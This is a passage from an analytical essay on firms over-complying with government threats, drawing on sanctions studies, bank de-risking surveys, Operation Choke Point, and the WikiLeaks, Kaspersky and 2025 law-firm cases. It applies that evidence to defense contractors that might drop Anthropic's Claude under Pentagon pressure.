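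The Conversation's *Financial sanctions*, an account of the research for general readers, explains this as a trade-off between expected profit and the costs of checking clients and possible litigation. Checks are expensive in Germany because wages are high and data protection laws are strict. Elsewhere, checks may cost less, or the government may lack the resources to enforce the rules. Expensive checks lower V, the yearly gain from the tie, and weak enforcement lowers p, so the pattern fits the model well.

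The increase abroad has two possible explanations. Efing and colleagues suggest in the 2018 version that banking groups may have moved legal business to places with less paperwork, in which case the parent banks in Germany were giving up loans that the law allowed. Alternatively, the affiliates may have been making loans that the law prohibited. Without borrowers' names, nobody can tell how much of the increase each explanation accounts for.

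The shift also involved little money. At the end of 2015, affiliates outside the FATF held only 2.6% of the assets that all the German banks' foreign affiliates owned in sanctioned countries, so even a 66% increase in their holdings would have replaced little of what other banks withdrew.

### Lending next door to a sanctioned country

Firms' dealings with countries that sanctions don't target are a better test of over-compliance. *Secondary effects of financial sanctions* (Newman and Zhang, 2024) examines multinational banks' lending before and after the 2010 sanctions on Iran, and estimates that the sanctions reduced lending to Iran's neighbors by about 14% and to its political allies by about 12%.

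Newman and Zhang propose two mechanisms. "Target leakage" concerns places from which money might reach Iran. A loan to a trading company in a neighboring country could end up paying for Iranian goods, and the bank might be held responsible. "Political cascades" concern states aligned with Iran, to which a bank may fear the sanctions will spread.

Some of the caution was probably justified, since a few of those loans may have financed Iranian trade. The sanctions could also have hurt neighboring economies and reduced their demand for credit. But banks from offshore financial centers increased their lending to the affected countries by about a third, which would be surprising if demand had fallen. As with the German affiliates, lending grew where supervision was lighter.

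Research on more recent sanctions supports the same conclusion. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) examines banks' relationships with their correspondents, the banks that handle foreign-currency payments for them. It covers 2021 to 2025, when Western governments were adding many banks to their sanctions lists. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the share of sanctioned banks with a dollar correspondent fell from 87% before they were listed to 28% afterwards.

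Unsanctioned banks in Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia also lost dollar, euro and pound connections. The opposite might have been expected, because customers of the sanctioned banks needed other banks to send dollars through. Matvos and Neiman think de-risking is the likely cause. The evidence on motive is indirect, though, and these countries may also have needed fewer dollar accounts as their trade with the West shrank. The number of connections also doesn't measure how much money moved through them.

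### Secondary sanctions that governments seldom impose

A threat can drive firms from a market even if the government rarely carries it out. *Secondary Sanctions' Implications and the Transatlantic Relationship*, a 2019 paper by the Atlantic Council and the banking trade body UK Finance, observed that the United States had been very restrained in imposing secondary sanctions. Many foreign companies nevertheless changed their behavior because they could not do without access to the dollar and the US market. UK Finance's members would benefit from clearer rules, so the group had an interest in stressing the effects of uncertainty.

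The clearest example of over-compliance followed the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. The European Union stayed in the deal, but European firms gave up their Iranian business because they could not risk losing access to the US financial system (Kyiv School of Economics, 2025). European efforts to reassure them failed.

These firms over-complied in that they obeyed a foreign rule that did not bind them. But they understood the threat correctly, because the US government was threatening to punish firms for the business they gave up. A bank that stops lending to Iran's neighbors goes further, because it avoids business that the US government has not targeted.

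The US government made a broader threat in December 2023. A new executive order let the Treasury punish foreign banks that "knowingly or unknowingly" handled significant transactions for certain sanctioned Russian entities, as Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) explains. A bank that can be punished for an honest mistake has reason to avoid any client who might have ties to a sanctioned entity.

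Koning (2024), who writes a blog about money, reported that the Treasury's list for this purpose contained about 1,200 names and that foreign banks could still serve other Russians. Turkish exports to Russia kept falling in the months after the order. The decline is consistent with over-compliance, but the exports were not compared with similar exports that the order did not affect. Some or all of the decline could have come from banks refusing payments for the 1,200 names on the list.

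### Goods that no one had banned

The best estimate of over-compliance comes from data on exports to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Nine authorities, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea, banned many products and promised more bans if the war went on, without saying which products would be next. They often banned the same product in different months, and some never banned it.

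*Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) bases a comparison on goods whose export the United States had banned but South Korea had not. Suppose the United States banned exports of a certain pump in March 2022. A Korean manufacturer of the same pump had good reason to expect a Korean ban. But if South Korea had still not banned the pump by the end of 2023, Korean law would have allowed the manufacturer to keep selling it until then.

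Egorov and colleagues used Russian customs records for thousands of narrowly defined products to test whether such sales fell more than other trade. They allowed for anything that affected all of a country's exports to Russia in a given month, such as consumer boycotts or closed airspace, and for anything that affected a product regardless of which country exported it, such as a fall in Russian demand for pumps. The estimates below are changes in the weight of goods shipped, relative to the period before the war.

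| Exports to Russia | Estimated fall |
|---|---|
| Goods banned after April 2022, in the months before the ban | 34% |
| The same goods, once the ban was in force | 47% |
| Goods the exporter's government had not banned by the end of 2023, but another government had banned in March 2022 | 34% |
| The same, where the first foreign ban came in April 2022 | A clear fall for three months, then almost none |
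| The same, where the first foreign ban came in May 2022 or later | 20% |

The 34% fall before a ban is anticipatory compliance. Egorov and colleagues found no sign in direct trade of the opposite response, in which exporters rush goods to Russia before a ban starts.

The lower three rows show something much closer to pure over-compliance, because the expected ban never came during the study. For products first banned in March 2022, the threat alone cut trade by almost three-quarters as much as an actual ban did. These products were not typical, however. They made up 27% of the observations in this part of the study, while products first banned in April made up 59%, and the effect for the April products soon faded.

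The timing supports the prediction that vague threats cause more exits than precise ones. As the war went on, exporters had more past bans to help them guess the next ones. Trade that was about to be banned began to fall more sharply before the ban, while trade that would remain legal fell less. Egorov and colleagues treat this pattern as only suggestive, because governments may have saved particular kinds of product for later rounds.

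Small reductions in legal trade can add up to a large loss if the threat covers enough of it. Egorov and colleagues estimate that the escalation of sanctions after April 2022 reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion over 2022 and 2023, or about a month and a half of its prewar imports. Two-thirds of that loss came from trade that was under threat but never banned. Imports of each threatened product fell less than those of a banned one, but far more trade was threatened than banned.

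The two-thirds is a share of the $36 billion, which leaves out the direct effect of the bans that governments imposed in March and April 2022. Those were about 87% of all their bans, counted by trade flows. Over-compliance with threats alone would be a smaller share of the sanctions' whole effect.

Egorov and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the effect of the threat. They could identify only some of the goods that exporters thought were at risk, and their method misses any fear that affected all trade equally. But other errors could have made their estimate too high. A company that made the pump in both America and Korea might have stopped all sales to protect its reputation. US export rules can also cover foreign goods with American parts, so some of the Korean sales may have been illegal.

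Exporters to Russia may also have been unusually alert, because governments rarely announce as openly as they did in 2022 that more sanctions are coming. Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch (2022) studied many episodes of financial sanctions in *Smart or Smash?* and found strong reactions in advance for financial assets but only weak ones for goods and services. They also found that sanctions work mainly by ending some dealings altogether, and less by shrinking the ones that continue.

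The studies that come closest to isolating over-compliance put it at about 12% to 14% of lending for Iran's neighbors and allies, and at between almost nothing and 34% of trade for Russia. The lower figures are probably more typical, because the 34% applies only to products first banned in March 2022, which made up about a quarter of the observations on threatened trade.

### From banks to AI contractors

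The more a firm relies on a single government, the more directly the sanctions research should apply to it. A bank needs access to dollars, which the US government can take away, and a defense contractor needs orders from the Pentagon.

Newman and Zhang's mechanisms also have plausible counterparts among AI labs' customers and investors. A contractor that refuses software because the supplier's programmers use Claude is worried about leakage, and an investor who avoids another lab because it has similar red lines is worried about a cascade. The German evidence suggests that a large company might keep Claude in a subsidiary with no defense work, at least if officials cannot easily find out. If contractors behave like exporters to Russia, they should give up lawful uses most often in the first months, before anyone knows how far the threat extends.

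The size of these effects is harder to apply to other kinds of firms, because dollar clearing has no good substitute. By Matvos and Neiman's measure, ten banks account for 77% of the dollar network's connectivity. Unsanctioned banks in the four heavily sanctioned countries turned to the Chinese yuan, but elsewhere the yuan's share of the shortest payment routes rose by only about one percentage point between 2021 and 2025. An international bank that loses access to dollar clearing may lose most of its foreign business. A software company that makes 5% of its sales to the Pentagon can survive losing those sales, but a missile manufacturer probably could not survive losing the Pentagon as a customer.

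Banks also had actual penalties to study, since BNP Paribas had already paid billions of dollars by the time European firms were deciding whether to leave Iran in 2018. Contractors in February 2026 had no comparable record of firms punished for using a disfavored AI model, so they had to estimate both p and L from what officials said. Some might reasonably have treated the threat as a bluff.

Other differences make a lab more exposed than a sanctioned country. When multinational banks withdrew from Iran's neighbors, borrowers there still needed money, so offshore lenders could take the banks' place. A company that stops using Claude creates no unmet need that would attract another customer, so the lab has to find one. The partner may also lose less by leaving. An exporter who abandons Russia loses the whole market, while a contractor who stops using Claude can switch to another chatbot and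 may lose only whatever advantage Claude had over it.

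## Surveys and official inquiries into closed bank accounts

Trade and lending figures can show that firms gave up lawful business, but researchers have to infer the reason. Surveys and official inquiries collect the firms' own explanations. Most of this evidence is about de-risking by banks. The two main explanations for these account closures are that banks feared their regulators, or that checking the clients came to cost more than their business was worth. An official's threat works through fear, so it matters how many of the closures fear can explain.

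### Banks that serve other banks

A small Caribbean bank with no office in New York can send dollars abroad through its correspondent, an American bank where it has an account. If the American bank closes the account, the small bank's customers may lose access to dollars.

The World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015) draws on surveys covering 2012 to mid-2015. Responses came from 110 of 137 banking authorities, 20 of 24 large international banks and 170 of 433 local and regional banks. Of the 91 authorities that completed the survey, 49 reported that their banks had lost correspondent relationships. Fifteen of the 20 large banks held fewer accounts for foreign banks than before, and 16 had ended all correspondent relationships in certain countries.

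These proportions do not describe banks in general, because the World Bank chose many participants after hearing that they might be having trouble. Ninety-two of the local and regional banks had replaced a lost account or found another arrangement, and only ten had been unable to, although some replacements were slow to arrange and cost more. Later counts by the Bank for International Settlements, based on payment messages instead of opinions, show that the number of active correspondents kept falling while the value of payments grew.

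The World Bank also asked why the relationships had ended. Respondents could choose several reasons.

| Reason for ending or restricting relationships | Banking authorities | Large international banks | Local and regional banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of profit | 64% | 80% | 46% |
| Overall appetite for risk | 55% | 85% | 37% |
| Concern about money laundering or terrorist financing | 48% | 95% | 19% |
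| Cost or difficulty of checking customers | 36% | 65% | 15% |
| Enforcement actions | 9% | 40% | 8% |

Nineteen of the 20 large banks cited money laundering or terrorist financing as a reason and 16 cited lack of profit, so at least 15 must have cited both. The local banks mentioned money laundering far less often, perhaps because the large banks had not told them the real reason. Some authorities had noticed that banks now blamed compliance costs, when earlier they had talked about reorganizing their business. The World Bank could not tell whether the banks' motives had changed or only their explanations.

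The follow-up interviews contain clearer signs of fear. Some large banks left countries because other banks had left and they did not want to be "the last man standing", much as the cascade model predicts. One bank in a small offshore center preemptively closed the accounts of all its money transfer customers to protect its own access to dollars. In another small financial center, the US Treasury's financial crime unit named one bank as a money laundering concern. That bank lost all its foreign correspondent banks, and the other banks there lost a significant number of theirs, although they had no dealings with it.

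### Banks near the Mexican border

*Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses a more representative sample. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to know their customers and report suspicious transactions, which is hard near the Mexican border, where many businesses handle large amounts of cash and make cross-border payments. GAO surveyed 406 banks, including all 115 that operated in the border region, about the years 2014 to 2016. The weighted response rate was 46.5%.

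About 80% of the border banks had closed accounts for reasons related to money laundering. That figure does not measure de-risking, because GAO's definition excludes closures based on credible evidence of suspicious or illegal activity. Many of the banks had also limited or refused accounts for whole types of business, such as money transfer companies and foreign firms. The estimates below have margins of error of up to about 12 percentage points.

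| Reason given by border banks | For limiting or refusing business accounts | For closing accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The type of customer was outside the bank's risk tolerance | 88% | Not asked |
| The type of customer drew heightened scrutiny from regulators | 80% | 63% |
| The bank could not manage the risk | 69% | 48% |
| Risk to the bank's reputation | 65% | 68% |
| The cost of compliance made the type of customer unprofitable | 64% | 40% |
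| Compliance staff might be personally liable | 39% | 26% |
| The bank had reported suspicious activity in the account | Not asked | 93% |
| The customer did not provide enough information | Not asked | 80% |

More banks cited scrutiny than cost for both kinds of decision. However, citing scrutiny doesn't necessarily mean a bank was afraid, because scrutiny can mean longer or more frequent examinations, which take up staff time even if the bank expects to pass.

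Conversely, fear may explain some closures that look like ordinary compliance. Some bankers told GAO that they reported activity they did not find suspicious, to avoid criticism from examiners. Some banks automatically close an account after a certain number of reports. Such a bank could therefore close an account because of reports it filed to protect itself, while its records would show a closure for suspicious activity.

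The interviews also suggest that banks consider the largest possible loss. One bank stayed out of a border town where it could have done a lot of business, because penalties for mistakes there might shut down the whole bank. Another explained that many banks had stopped serving cross-border businesses after US authorities imposed more than $1.9 billion in penalties on HSBC, a British bank, in 2012.

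A few large banks can account for most of the closures in a region. Fifteen banks reported closing 5,396 personal accounts in the border region in 2016, and one very large bank closed 4,402 of them. A count of cautious banks would not show this concentration. Counting an AI lab's customers could have the same problem if one large company canceled thousands of subscriptions while many small ones kept theirs.

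GAO's data on branch closures give another reason not to rely only on banks' explanations. Six of the ten border banks that discussed closures said compliance problems had not contributed. Yet in GAO's statistical model of counties nationwide, a county with 200 suspicious activity reports per billion dollars of deposits was about 8 percentage points more likely to lose a branch in the next year than a county with none. The model could not separate the effect of the compliance burden from that of the underlying crime, so the banks may have been right. But they may also have counted a branch as unprofitable without considering how much of its cost came from compliance.

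### Charities whose payments were delayed

Charities that work abroad depend on banks to move money into poor and dangerous countries. Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017) found that two-thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with financial services, and that 15% had it constantly or regularly. Eckert, who led the study, testified to Congress in *International and Domestic Implications of De-Risking* (2018) that the figures came from telephone interviews with a random sample of 305 charities, with a margin of error of 5.4%.

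Banks more often slowed the charities down than refused or closed their accounts. Of the charities, 37% had transfers delayed, 26% received unusual requests for documents, 10% were refused an account and 6% lost one. Delays can still do serious harm. Eckert described a payment for a hospital in Aleppo that took six months and arrived after the siege of the city was over. An AI lab could face something similar if contractors kept their existing subscriptions but postponed every new purchase until their lawyers approved it.

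According to GAO's *Humanitarian Assistance* (2018), partners on 7 of 18 selected US government aid projects reported problems with banks. In Venezuela, according to *GAO report shows US sanctions impact humanitarian assistance* (Welsh, 2021), all nine organizations running projects for the US aid agency had payments rejected or delayed, or accounts closed, because of concern about sanctions. Problems seem to be much more common where the US government is openly hostile to a regime, although neither sample was random.

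Charities often don't know why their money is late, and some delays have nothing to do with banks' fear of penalties. In a survey of British charities described by Mercadante, 32% had waited longer because their bank had misplaced documents they had already sent. Banks' incentives still favor caution, however. Scott Paul of the charity Oxfam America complained that US regulators impose "steep penalties for undercompliance but none for overcompliance".

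### Operation Choke Point

The closest domestic parallel to pressure on an AI lab's partners is Operation Choke Point, which the US Justice Department ran from 2013 to 2017. The department's lawyers wanted to stop fraudulent merchants from taking money from consumers' bank accounts. These merchants often reached the banking system through payment processors, companies that handle payments for many merchants. In November 2012 the lawyers proposed investigating the processors and the banks that served them.

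From February to August 2013, the Justice Department issued 60 subpoenas, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015). It issued them under a 1989 law that allows civil penalties for fraud affecting a federally insured bank and requires no judge's approval for subpoenas. A subpoena only demands information, but the House Oversight Committee's *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014) reports that the department predicted in its initial proposal that banks would be "sensitive" to the risk of a federal investigation and would immediately scrutinize their clients.

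The prediction was correct. In September 2013, officials reported internally that many banks had stopped processing payments for internet payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans that can carry very high annual interest rates. They called this "a significant accomplishment". They also recognized that their investigation might be causing over-compliance, with banks dropping legitimate lenders, but decided not to change their plans. They thought it was up to those lenders to persuade the banks that their business was lawful.

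The department had a serious case for its approach. A bank that ignores clear warning signs can help a fraudster steal from thousands of people. When banks examined the payday lenders more closely, they found substantial reasons to doubt that the loans were legal, so some of the account closures were ordinary compliance. By July 2015 the department had filed civil actions against three financial institutions. JD Supra reported that an internal review found that the department's lawyers had not committed professional misconduct.

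A list of suspect trades made the pressure on banks seem broader. In 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises thousands of mostly small banks, published an article that named 30 types of merchant associated with "high-risk" activities. The list included Ponzi schemes and debt consolidation scams, but also gun shops, coin dealers, dating services and tobacco sellers. The article did not forbid banks to serve any of them, but many of the Justice Department's subpoenas came with a copy of FDIC guidance that contained a similar, shorter list. The department's lawyers said they had enclosed the guidance to explain the risks of payment processors, though a bank could easily have read it as a list of clients to avoid.

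Banks gave their clients various reasons for closing accounts. A trade group for check cashers and lenders sent Congress closure letters, four of which the House Oversight Committee printed. Bank of America mentioned "current regulatory trends", and Hancock Bank wrote that it could not manage the account under the heightened scrutiny its regulators required. Fifth Third Bank said payday lenders were outside its risk tolerance. Bank of Hawaii mainly cited the rising expense of serving such clients. The trade group had an interest in blaming regulators, so the letters cannot show how common each reason was.

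The FDIC's inspector general examined 23 banks and interviewed executives at 19, as well as 106 current and former FDIC staff. It concluded that the agency's part in the operation had been "inconsequential" and found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks. The executives said that regulators had not pressed them to drop existing clients on the list, except payday lenders. Some still believed that the FDIC discouraged banks from serving the listed merchants, which suggests that a published list can create that impression without any official calling a bank.

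The most forceful pressure the inspector general found, in a case unrelated to the list, was on three banks that offered loans against customers' expected tax refunds. After failing to persuade them to stop, the FDIC sent hundreds of examiners in 2011 to make unannounced inspections of 250 tax preparers in 36 states and collect evidence against one of the banks. By April 2012 all three had stopped offering the loans. They resisted much longer than banks that dropped a payday lender, perhaps because the loans were their own product and earned them more.

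The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014) was more critical of the agency than the inspector general was. It found that the FDIC had meant its list to influence banks, and that officials had discussed how to make sure that bankers "get the message". This does not necessarily contradict the inspector general, because officials who wanted banks to avoid certain merchants would have had little need to press each bank if the list was enough.

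Nobody knows how many accounts banks closed because of the operation. The committee had documents and a selection of complaints, but no count. The 23 banks the inspector general reviewed were not a representative sample of the 4,138 that the FDIC supervised. The FDIC kept no central record of its letters to banks about payday lenders' payments. The inspector general found two letters that discouraged banks from handling these payments, but could not say how many more there were.

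Both inquiries may also be biased. The committee's Republican leaders opposed the Obama administration's program. The FDIC still supervised the bankers whom the inspector general interviewed, so they may have been reluctant to accuse it of misconduct.

Payday lenders sued the FDIC and other bank regulators in 2014, and the case ended in a settlement in May 2019. The FDIC acknowledged that some employees had acted against its policies toward payday lenders, but no court ruled on how many closures they had caused. The Justice Department had already ended Operation Choke Point in August 2017, after the change of administration. The Daily Signal's *Trump Justice Department Ends Operation Choke Point* (2017) reports that five House Republicans had asked for this shortly before.

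### The 2025 order on fair banking

President Trump took up the issue again on 7 August 2025 in an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, which cited Operation Choke Point as an example of official pressure on banks. He told regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and examination manuals. Almost any unpopular client can harm a bank's reputation, so the term had given examiners a vague reason to object to lawful businesses. Reputation risk had been the FDIC's main stated concern in the two letters about payday lenders. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a rule to stop examiners from penalizing banks over reputation risk.

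Trump also ordered regulators to look for banks that had turned customers away over their politics, religion or lawful business. In December 2025 the Comptroller's office published preliminary findings on the nine largest national banks. It found that between 2020 and 2023 the banks had restricted services to some lawful industries or put those clients through extra review. The industries included oil and gas, coal, firearms, tobacco and private prisons.

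These findings show that large banks avoided whole classes of client, but not that officials made them do it. Some of the restrictions were public environmental commitments, which a bank might make to please investors or customers. The new policy also creates the opposite pressure, because a bank that fears punishment for closing accounts may keep a client it has good reason to drop. It may also tell investigators that an earlier government forced its past closures.

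### Cost or fear

Many of the clients that banks dropped made them little money. Checking where a money transfer company's cash comes from can take a lot of staff time, and a bank that loses money on an account has reason to close it even if it doesn't fear regulators. On this view, the closures are a business decision, and officials are responsible only for the cost of the checks that the law requires.

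The surveys cannot neatly separate unprofitability from fear as a reason for closing accounts, because fear can make an account unprofitable. Suppose a bank earns $3,000 a year from a money transfer shop and spends $1,000 on the checks required by law, which leaves the account profitable. But the bank does not know what its examiner will accept, so it spends another $2,500 on checks. The account now loses $500 a year, and the bank can truthfully say that it closed the account because it was unprofitable. If the law had required all $3,500 of checks, fear would not have caused the closure.

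A senior Treasury official described a similar process in a 2015 speech that GAO summarizes. Banks expected higher compliance costs because they were unsure what supervisors wanted and what would happen if they got it wrong. Sometimes these expected costs outweighed the gain from a new client.

Asking banks which of the two reasons drove them does not settle much. Eckert cites figures from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, in which perceived risk made up 35% of the reasons banks gave in 2017 for dropping certain customers, and the extra checks made up 34%. The GAO survey supports fear somewhat more, since 80% of the border banks that limited accounts cited regulators' scrutiny and 64% cited cost. But those percentages mean that at least 44% of these banks cited both.

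Blaming the regulator also spares firms an argument with the client and supports their case for lighter rules. GAO recommended that regulators review how their rules affected banks' willingness to serve customers, a review many banks would welcome. A firm speaking to its own regulator has reason not to blame it. A defense contractor might tell Anthropic that the Pentagon had left it no choice but to drop Claude, and tell the Pentagon that it had never been satisfied with Claude.

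Banks' actions are better evidence of their motives than the reasons they gave. "Last man standing" exits are hard to explain by cost alone, because checking a client does not become much more expensive when a rival bank leaves the country. Cost alone also doesn't easily explain why the offshore bank dropped all its money transfer companies to keep its access to dollars. These cases show that fear caused some closures, but there are too few of them to show what share.

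Cost should explain less when contractors stop using an AI model than when banks close accounts. A bank has to pay to monitor a risky client for as long as it keeps the account. A contractor that uses Claude for office work has no comparable expense, unless it has to certify where it does and does not use the model.

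## Three cases of threats that worked through a target's partners

When a bank closes the account of every money-transfer shop, it is usually responding to pressure over a whole class of client. Officials can also single out an organization by name, as Hegseth did with Anthropic. US officials singled out WikiLeaks in 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2017 and several American law firms in 2025. In all three cases, some of the target's partners stopped working with it before any law required them to.

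### WikiLeaks, 2010

WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing US diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010, together with several newspapers. The day before, the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, had told WikiLeaks in a letter that whoever supplied the cables had broken US law, and that the violation would continue as long as WikiLeaks kept them. On 30 November the staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon, which was hosting the site. Amazon removed it the next day, and Lieberman called on any other company hosting WikiLeaks to do the same.

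None of this had legal force, because a senator cannot order a company to drop a customer and Koh's letter made no demand of WikiLeaks' partners. Amazon denied that the government's inquiry had prompted its decision and said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. Tableau, a small software company, acknowledged that it took down charts of the cables because of Lieberman's public request.

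PayPal had closed WikiLeaks' account by 4 December, and according to Silicon UK, Visa and Mastercard banned WikiLeaks on 7 December. A PayPal executive at first said that the State Department had told the company WikiLeaks' activities were illegal. PayPal then said that no official had contacted it and that it had reviewed the account after reading Koh's letter, which would mean that officials influenced the company indirectly.

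The government's complaint was serious, because someone had unlawfully taken classified documents, some of which identified people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. A company can reasonably refuse to host such material. But in *A Free Irresponsible Press* (2011), the Harvard law professor Benkler writes that WikiLeaks at first published almost only cables that the newspapers had selected and, where necessary, redacted. He also quotes Robert Gates, then defense secretary, who thought the consequences for US foreign policy were "fairly modest". Benkler regards "extralegal cooperation" between the government and private companies as a major weakness of the online press.

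WikiLeaks' own figures are the main evidence of what it lost. Its founder, Julian Assange, said the blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue. Finextra's *WikiLeaks ceases publishing to fight 'financial blockade' as funds dwindle* reports that donations fell from around €100,000 a month in 2010 to €6,000 a month in 2011. Over eleven months, the loss would be about €1 million. Assange also claimed to have lost tens of millions of dollars, according to The World (2016). That could be true only if, without the blockade, the cables would have brought in far more donations than WikiLeaks had ever received.

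WikiLeaks did not agree to stop publishing secrets. It moved to other hosts and kept releasing cables, but in October 2011 it suspended publication to focus on raising money. Supporters later found ways around the blockade. From 2012 the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, accepted donations on WikiLeaks' behalf.

DataCell, an Icelandic company, also challenged the blockade in court. It had collected card donations for WikiLeaks until Valitor, which processed Visa payments in Iceland, ended its contract in July 2011. A Reykjavik court ruled a year later that Valitor had broken the contract, and Iceland's supreme court agreed in April 2013. In 2019 a court ordered Valitor to pay about 1.2 billion krónur (roughly $10 million) in damages, most of it to a company linked to WikiLeaks. The award suggests the losses were well above €1 million, but it came more than eight years after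 the blockade began.

### Kaspersky, 2017

Kaspersky's case began with a real security concern. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and US officials feared that the Russian government could force the company to help it spy. On 11 May 2017 the heads of six intelligence agencies told a Senate committee that they would not be comfortable with Kaspersky's software on their computers. On 11 July the agency that manages federal purchasing removed the company from two lists of approved suppliers. According to press reports that August, the FBI had been privately urging American companies to stop using the software.

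The electronics retailer Best Buy confirmed on 8 September that it had stopped selling Kaspersky's products. On 13 September, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to find the software within 30 days, plan its removal within 60 and start removing it after 90. The directive did not apply to shops or their customers, but Office Depot stopped selling the products within days.

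Both retailers therefore did more than the law required at the time, although Best Buy stopped selling Kaspersky's software before the directive and Office Depot stopped after it. Neither was necessarily wrong about the risk, since the Commerce Department did ban Kaspersky from selling its software to Americans in June 2024, almost seven years later.

There is less public evidence about when contractors left. Congress banned the software from federal systems in a law that Trump signed on 12 December 2017, and the ban took effect on 1 October 2018. The contracting rule that followed barred contractors from supplying the software to the government or using it to produce work under a federal contract. Contractors could still keep the software on computers they used only for other customers.

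Kaspersky told a court that federal agencies' licenses were worth less than $54,000, or about 0.03% of its annual US sales. By its own figures, its North American sales fell by 8% in 2017 and 25% in 2018, while its worldwide revenue grew. Most of the damage therefore came from people and companies that the government had not ordered to do anything. Some of them, such as shoppers with no government contracts to protect, may have switched to another antivirus program simply because they believed the warnings about Russian spying.

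To reassure its critics, Kaspersky offered in October 2017 to let outsiders inspect its source code, and it later moved some of its data processing to Switzerland. It also sued twice and lost both cases, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the result in November 2018. The government objected to Kaspersky's exposure to Russian law, which the company could not remove by changing a policy. Anthropic's case differs because officials told it exactly which contract terms would end the dispute.

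### The orders against law firms, 2025

On 6 March 2025 Trump signed an executive order against Perkins Coie, a law firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. By 9 April he had signed similar orders against Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* explains that the orders against the four firms that sued sought to restrict their access to federal buildings and officials, suspend their lawyers' security clearances and make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms. These orders also threatened the clients' government contracts.

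The disclosure rule gave clients a reason to leave even if no agency canceled a contract. An aircraft manufacturer that used Perkins Coie only for its patents would have had to report this to the Pentagon, and could have avoided doing so by changing lawyers. The orders were formal instructions to agencies, but they did not directly forbid clients from hiring a targeted firm.

Perkins Coie told the court that its 15 largest clients, which brought in almost a quarter of its revenue, all held, sought or worked under federal contracts. It said several clients had taken their work away within days. As a party to the case, the firm had an interest in showing harm, but Judge Beryl Howell found the evidence convincing. On 12 March she temporarily blocked much of the order, including the contractor rule. Techdirt's *Judge To Trump* (2025) reports that she compared the order to the Queen of Hearts'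 "Off with their heads!" in *Alice in Wonderland* and said that "this cannot be the reality we are living under".

### Why Paul Weiss settled

Trump signed his order against Paul Weiss on 14 March, two days after Howell's ruling. The firm's lawyers therefore had good reason to think they could win in court, but the firm settled six days after the order.

Brad Karp, the firm's chairman, explained the decision in an email to colleagues. He wrote that the firm had prepared to sue, but that winning would not have solved its main problem, because clients saw the firm as "persona non grata" with the administration. Some clients had said they could not stay, and rival firms were trying to recruit its clients and lawyers. Karp thought the order could easily have destroyed the firm.

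Karp had reason to stress the danger because he had to defend an unpopular decision to his own staff, but his reasoning closely matches the theory. A court can remove a client's legal duty to report that it hired a law firm, but the client may still believe that officials will remember. Competition increased the danger, because a client could easily find another good firm and each departure made the next one more likely.

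Eight more firms settled over the next three weeks, although Trump had signed no order against any of them.

| Date of settlement (2025) | Firms | Free legal work pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Paul Weiss | $40 million |
| 28 March | Skadden | $100 million |
| 1 April | Willkie Farr | $100 million |
| 2 April | Milbank | $100 million |
| 11 April | Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | $125 million each |
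| 11 April | Cadwalader | $100 million |

The pledges total $940 million. *Trump reaches deals with 5 law firms* (2025) reports that the work under the last five deals was for causes such as helping veterans and fighting antisemitism. Those firms also had to disavow "illegal" diversity programs. In return, the administration withdrew letters demanding information about hiring practices at four of the five firms. The letters came from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination. Some settlements included a promise to hire lawyers from across the political spectrum, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*.

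Trump signed his orders against Jenner & Block and WilmerHale on 25 and 27 March, within a week of Paul Weiss's settlement, and later deals cost more than the first. This fits the idea that officials may reuse a threat they have seen work, but Trump might have signed the orders even if Paul Weiss had not settled.

### What the settlements cost

The pledges were small for a big law firm. Kirkland's $125 million was about 1.4% of its 2024 revenue of roughly $8.8 billion, and the firm could spread the work over several years. By November 2026, Kirkland had done 6,491 hours of free work for federal agencies and an investment entity tied to a US trade deal with Japan, according to The Dispute Index's *Kirkland & Ellis free legal work for the Trump administration* (2026). The firm valued the work at $11.8 million, or about $1,800 an hour. That included about $4 million for the Commerce Department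 and $2.2 million for the Defense Department, according to ABA Journal's *Kirkland provided $11.8M in free legal work for Trump administration* (2026).

The firm also estimated that it had done $18.7 million of free work for outside clients in the agreed causes, a figure Elias cites in *Big Law sold out to save itself*. About nineteen months after the deal, the two amounts together come to about a quarter of its pledge. Kirkland might have done some of this work for free without the deal. Nobody yet knows how much the other firms have done.

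Kirkland kept some independence. It refused to help rename the Kennedy Center or to represent a veterans' group that supported Trump's planned triumphal arch. In a letter to three Democratic lawmakers, Eggleston (2025), a Kirkland partner, wrote that the firm could turn down any matter and that the deal had not changed which matters it would accept. Bloomberg Government's *Kirkland Pressed by Democrats on Epshteyn's Role in Trump Deal* (2026) reports that the lawmakers call the deal coerced, noting that it came directly after the threat of an investigation and of the penalties other firms had faced. Kirkland denies that it traded free work for protection.

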